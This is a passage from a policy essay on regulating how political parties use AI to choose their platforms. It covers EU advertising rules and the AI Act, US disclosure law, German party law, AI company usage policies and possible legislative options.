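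An agreement on procedure would be easier to check than a ban. Riverside and Harbour could each promise to write down their aims, draft positions before consulting a model and put real alternatives to their members. An auditor bound to secrecy could then compare the dates on the drafts with the records of each party's AI accounts, read the log and interview staff. Publishing auditors' findings has a precedent in Vienna. NEOS's *Fairnessabkommen für den Wien-Wahlkampf 2025* (2025) describes how outside auditors examine each party's report on its campaign spending and the city's audit office publishes their findings.

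The auditor would still miss a leader who asks a chatbot on a personal phone. The members' vote is much harder to fake, because hundreds of delegates know whether they saw a serious alternative and could have chosen it.

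## What regulators and AI companies can do

Rival parties find it hard to enforce an agreement to limit their use of AI, but a parliament can impose one rule on all of them, and an AI company can put conditions in every customer's contract. Most of the rules in place in late 2026 concern the messages that voters receive. They have much less effect on a party leader who asks a model which housing policy would win the most votes.

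### European limits on political advertising

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers the preparation and distribution of political messages, whether a party hires an agency or does the work itself. Political advertisements need a label and details such as who paid for them. The strictest rules concern online targeting:

- A party may not profile people using sensitive data, which includes their political opinions and religion.
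- It may use other personal data only if it collected the data from the people concerned and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising.
- It may not target anyone known to be at least a year below voting age.
- It must keep records of its targeting and assess the risks every year.

If the Riverside Party were in the EU, it could show its "Lower rents" advertisement to people who had told it they were tenants and had agreed to this use of that information. It could not buy a list of tenants from a data broker. It also could not target people because their browsing suggested they were left-wing, even if that guess was wrong. It could still send newsletters to its members and former members.

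Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, and both blamed the new rules. *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, an encyclopedia article on the regulation, lists complaints that the rules defined political advertising too broadly and that companies lacked technical guidance. The European Commission published guidelines only two days before the rules took full effect, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*.

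The withdrawal probably affects campaigns more than the targeting rules do, because parties can no longer buy even an untargeted advertisement on Facebook or YouTube. It also stops parties from using Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit people to talk to a chatbot, as Chen and colleagues did. Parties with long mailing lists or large online followings have presumably lost the least. The effect on votes is unknown. The withdrawal might make platform strategy more important, since a party that can't buy an audience has more reason to look for a policy that people will talk about unprompted.

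Data protection law also limits how a party can build simulated voters. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a party needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to process someone's political opinions. Riverside would need one to give a model a description of an identifiable voter that included their past vote. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous survey data, which would work just as well for ranking three housing policies. The advertising rules also don't seem to cover a consultant's advice to adopt a rent freeze, because the consultant hasn't prepared a message.

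### The AI Act's entry on elections

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating platform advice. It places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. One entry covers systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. It excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as administrative and logistical campaign tools.

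Suppose Riverside buys a program that ranks housing policies by predicted votes. The program is meant to help win an election, so the first sentence seems to cover it. But voters never see the ranking, only a promise to freeze rents that Riverside's leaders have adopted and announced, so the second sentence probably excludes the program.

A court would probably reject the argument that the leaders are people directly exposed to the ranking, because somebody always reads a campaign tool's output and the exclusion would then cover almost nothing. A better argument is that choosing a party's policies is hardly administration or logistics, but those are only examples of what the exclusion covers.

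General-purpose chatbots can also fall outside the high-risk category, because classification depends on what the provider intends the system for, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT as a tool for influencing elections. A party that built a voter-persuasion bot on such a model could take on the provider's duties, but a party that only asked the model for advice probably would not.

Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, and organisations that use these systems must keep logs for at least six months. These duties would apply to a chatbot that canvasses for Riverside, but probably not to the model that chose its policies. This is unfortunate, because the duties would suit a party whose leaders have started to approve whichever option the model ranks first.

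They also don't apply yet. They were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The new date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). France is due to elect a president before then.

Other parts of the Act do little to fill the gap. Organisations must label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, as a party would for its manifesto. Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, suggests that some uses of AI in elections could be "intolerable" under the Act's prohibitions, particularly where they manipulate citizens, but asking a model what voters want doesn't manipulate anyone.

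### Disclosure and free speech in the United States

Candidates for Congress have to report what they spend and whom they pay. The Washington Post searched these reports and found 39 candidates who had paid for an OpenAI subscription, along with about 30 parties and political action committees, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). The Republican National Committee was OpenAI's largest political customer, spending roughly $9,700. Two candidates said they had used their subscriptions for advertising, which OpenAI prohibits.

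These figures must understate how many campaigns use AI, since 57% of political consultants use it daily. A campaign has to itemise payments to a supplier only once they exceed $200, and a $20-a-month subscription would take eleven months to pass that threshold. If a consultant holds the subscription, the campaign may report only the consultant's fee. Even a complete list of payments to OpenAI would not show whether a candidate had used a model to edit a press release or to choose a tax policy.

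State laws mostly concern what voters see. More than 30 states limit campaign deepfakes, but they often have few resources for enforcement, and some of the laws face constitutional challenges. Consultants expect campaigns to leave more AI-generated advertising to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The AI industry now funds some of this outside spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the 2026 midterms to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups (which spend on elections without disclosing their donors). A member of Congress who proposed strict limits on AI in campaigns might therefore face well-funded opposition from the companies that supply it.

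American courts have also made strict rules difficult. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld requirements to disclose donations and spending but struck down limits on how much campaigns could spend. In *Eu v. San Francisco County Democratic Central Committee* (1989), it struck down California laws that dictated how parties organised their leadership and barred them from endorsing candidates in primaries. A law dictating who must approve a party's platform would probably meet the same objection.

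Internal strategy also has some legal protection. In *AFL-CIO v. FEC* (2003), a federal appeals court stopped the Federal Election Commission from publishing internal documents it had gathered in an investigation, partly because the documents could reveal political strategy to opponents. A candidate could make the same argument against having to publish conversations with a chatbot.

### Party conferences in Germany

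German law goes much further in requiring people to decide what a party stands for. Article 21 of the constitution, the Basic Law, requires parties to organise themselves democratically. Under the Political Parties Act, a conference of members or their delegates decides the party's programmes, and minorities must be able to get their proposals properly discussed. If Riverside were in Germany, members who wanted public building could use these rules to demand a debate on it.

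But German parties distinguish between a long-term programme of principles and a manifesto for one election. In 2021 the executives of the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party adopted a joint manifesto without a conference vote. So the rule is weaker for the document that matters most in a campaign. It also doesn't govern how delegates form their views. Most speakers in a conference debate could consult the same model that wrote the manifesto, and the conference could then approve it.

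### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit using its products for campaign messaging at scale, including automating outreach, deciding which voter gets which message and running a public campaign chatbot. The ban on targeted messages applies even if a person reviews each one. OpenAI confirmed the ban two weeks before the midterms, in an update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Campaigns may still use its products to write internal memos, summarise polls and analyse data for "policy development".

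Anthropic has moved in the other direction. It used to prohibit all campaign content, but relaxed this rule in September 2025 because users said it got in the way of policy research and political writing, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025). At the time, it kept a ban on uses that involved targeting voters. The democratic processes section of its current *Usage Policy* doesn't mention targeting. It prohibits false political information, for example, and mass automated messages that hide that they come from AI. In the tests described in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic counted creating campaign content as a legitimate request that its models should fulfil.

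Applied to Riverside, the two companies' rules and the AI Act's entry on elections come out roughly as follows.

| What Riverside does | OpenAI | Anthropic | AI Act's election entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has AI text thousands of voters | Prohibited | Allowed if honest and open about being AI | Probably included |
| Runs a chatbot to persuade voters | Prohibited | Allowed if honest and open about being AI | Probably included |
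| Asks a model which issues to stress | Allowed | Allowed | Probably excluded |
| Adopts whichever housing policy a model ranks first | Allowed | Allowed | Probably excluded |

The Republican strategist Eric Wilson complained to the Post that OpenAI's rules can seem contradictory. For example, a campaign may use ChatGPT to work out its plans for early-childhood education, but may not ask it for a post advertising them. OpenAI says it set its limits to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, and mass messaging is the more visible danger. But a campaign could follow all of these rules and still delegate its entire platform to AI.

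Anthropic could extend one of its existing rules to party platforms. When someone uses its models for advice or decisions on matters such as medical treatment or credit, a qualified person must meaningfully review the recommendation and have the authority to change it. The rule protects individuals whose health, finances or legal rights are at stake, but it doesn't cover a party choosing a rent policy that affects millions of tenants.

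### What a company could detect

A company would struggle to enforce such a rule. OpenAI has not consistently enforced even its ban on targeted messages. In late July and early August 2026, Post reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. It refused the same request about a month later. ChatGPT also wrote a candidate's fundraising email, then refused an identical request the same day.

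Parties' requests for platform advice are harder to identify than messaging at scale, which leaves traces such as thousands of similar texts, files of voters' details or a connection to a program that sends messages. A request for platform advice can be a single question. A party leader, a journalist or a student writing an essay could each ask, "Which of these three housing policies would win the most votes?"

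Suppose that one in 10,000 conversations about policy comes from a party choosing its platform, and that an AI company's software flags 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 that came from parties, along with about 10,000 others. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right, so acting on them would mostly punish ordinary users. Flags would be more accurate for accounts that parties had registered in their own names, but strategists could easily use personal accounts.

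Delegation is even harder to detect, because it depends on what party leaders do after they read the AI's answer. An AI company can't see whether they also read a poll, debated the policy at length or would have chosen it anyway. If a party runs a downloadable model on its own computers, the company can't see the party's questions either.

Companies have more control over how their models answer. A model could ask what a party wants to achieve before ranking policies by votes, and suggest options the staff had left out. It could also give a range for each forecast instead of a single number. These changes would help any user, so the company wouldn't need to know who was asking. Both companies test their models for political bias, and they could also test whether the models leave out important options when a party asks for strategic advice. A party could still tell the model to skip these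 steps and name the option likely to win the most votes.

### Warnings about targeted messages

Regulators often prefer disclosure because it leaves campaigns free to say what they like. But a label explaining how a campaign chose a message may not make people discount it. Carrella and colleagues tested this in three experiments on political advertisements suited to people who were either more or less open to new experiences. Each participant rated the text of 15 real British advertisements on a five-point scale. Ten matched the participant's personality, and five of those ten came with a pop-up warning that the advertisement might be targeting the participant.

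| Participants | Advantage of matched advertisements (scale points) | Reduction from the warning (scale points) |
|---|---|---|
| 666 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 432 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 669 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The warnings left most of the advantage in place. They removed between 12% and 37% of it, and only the reduction in the third experiment was statistically significant, by a narrow margin. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the effect of the warnings is practically zero. That goes a little too far, because their test for a negligible effect was lenient for an advantage this small. The effect in the third experiment counted as negligible even though the warning removed more than a third of the advantage.

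The participants rated how persuasive the advertisements seemed, and they knew the personality data came from surveys they had taken. People might react more strongly to a warning about data a company had collected without their knowledge.

A notice that AI had helped choose a party's platform would instead show voters something about how the party makes decisions. Voters might hold the use of AI against the leader. In Sweden, Ulf Kristersson's opponents attacked him just for asking AI for a second opinion. That reaction gives leaders a reason to consult AI less, but also to hide it when they do.

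### Five rules a legislature could adopt

Lawmakers who wanted to regulate platform advice directly would have at least five options. Each weakens some part of the argument that competition will push parties to delegate their platforms to AI, and each has a drawback.

| Rule | What it weakens | How a party could evade it | Freedom it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI's role in the platform | The slide from advice to delegation | Put the same vague notice on every manifesto | Privacy of internal debate |
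| Keep records for an auditor | The slide from advice to delegation | Consult a model on a personal phone | Privacy of internal strategy |
| Limit campaign spending | The votes AI wins for rich parties | Let outside groups spend the money | Freedom to campaign |
| Give all parties equal access to AI | The advantage over rivals | Train a model on private test results | Companies' choice of customers |
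| Require a members' body to adopt the platform | The slide from advice to delegation | Offer delegates no serious alternative | Parties' freedom to organise themselves |

Disclosure could backfire. If every manifesto carried a notice that AI had helped with it, party leaders would learn that their rivals were using AI but not whether it was winning them votes. That would encourage leaders to adopt AI too, in case it gave those rivals an advantage. A party could instead disclose which positions it had changed after consulting a model. This would tell voters much more, but nobody outside the party could check it.

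An audit can go into more detail than a public notice, because the auditor can keep the party's strategy confidential. EU parties already have to keep records of their online targeting, and a legislature could require similar records of how they chose their main policies. A government might use the audit to learn the opposition's plans, so the auditor would have to be independent of ministers and should probably start work only after the election. American courts might not allow an audit even with these safeguards.

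Spending limits would reduce the gains from message testing, which rise faster than a campaign's budget. But they would do almost nothing to reduce the use of AI platform advice, which costs very little. They could even make the advice more attractive, since a party that isn't allowed to outspend its rival has to find votes some other way.

Equal access would make competition fairer, but it would not make delegation less likely. Riverside and Harbour might both still adopt the model, and its mistakes would then affect both parties. Equal access is more useful as protection against AI companies, which could do a lot of damage by favouring one party or cutting another off in the last week of a campaign. A law could forbid both practices.

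A required vote by members is the most direct protection against delegation. For European parties it looks like the best of the five, if the law covers election manifestos and gives delegates the right to amend them. It would still intrude seriously on parties that prefer to let their leaders decide, and voters may reasonably like such parties. In the United States, a similar law would probably fail in court, so candidates would have to adopt the practice voluntarily.

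Parties seem to adopt AI more because they believe rivals are gaining from it than because of election results, yet none of these rules would help them find out whether AI forecasts are accurate. An election authority or a university could test the forecasts without restricting anyone. Before each referendum, it could publish several models' predictions alongside those of experienced party staff, then score them all after the vote. Party leaders would have less reason to fear falling behind if the models did no better than the staff. If the models did better, a small party could learn which ones to trust without paying a consultant.
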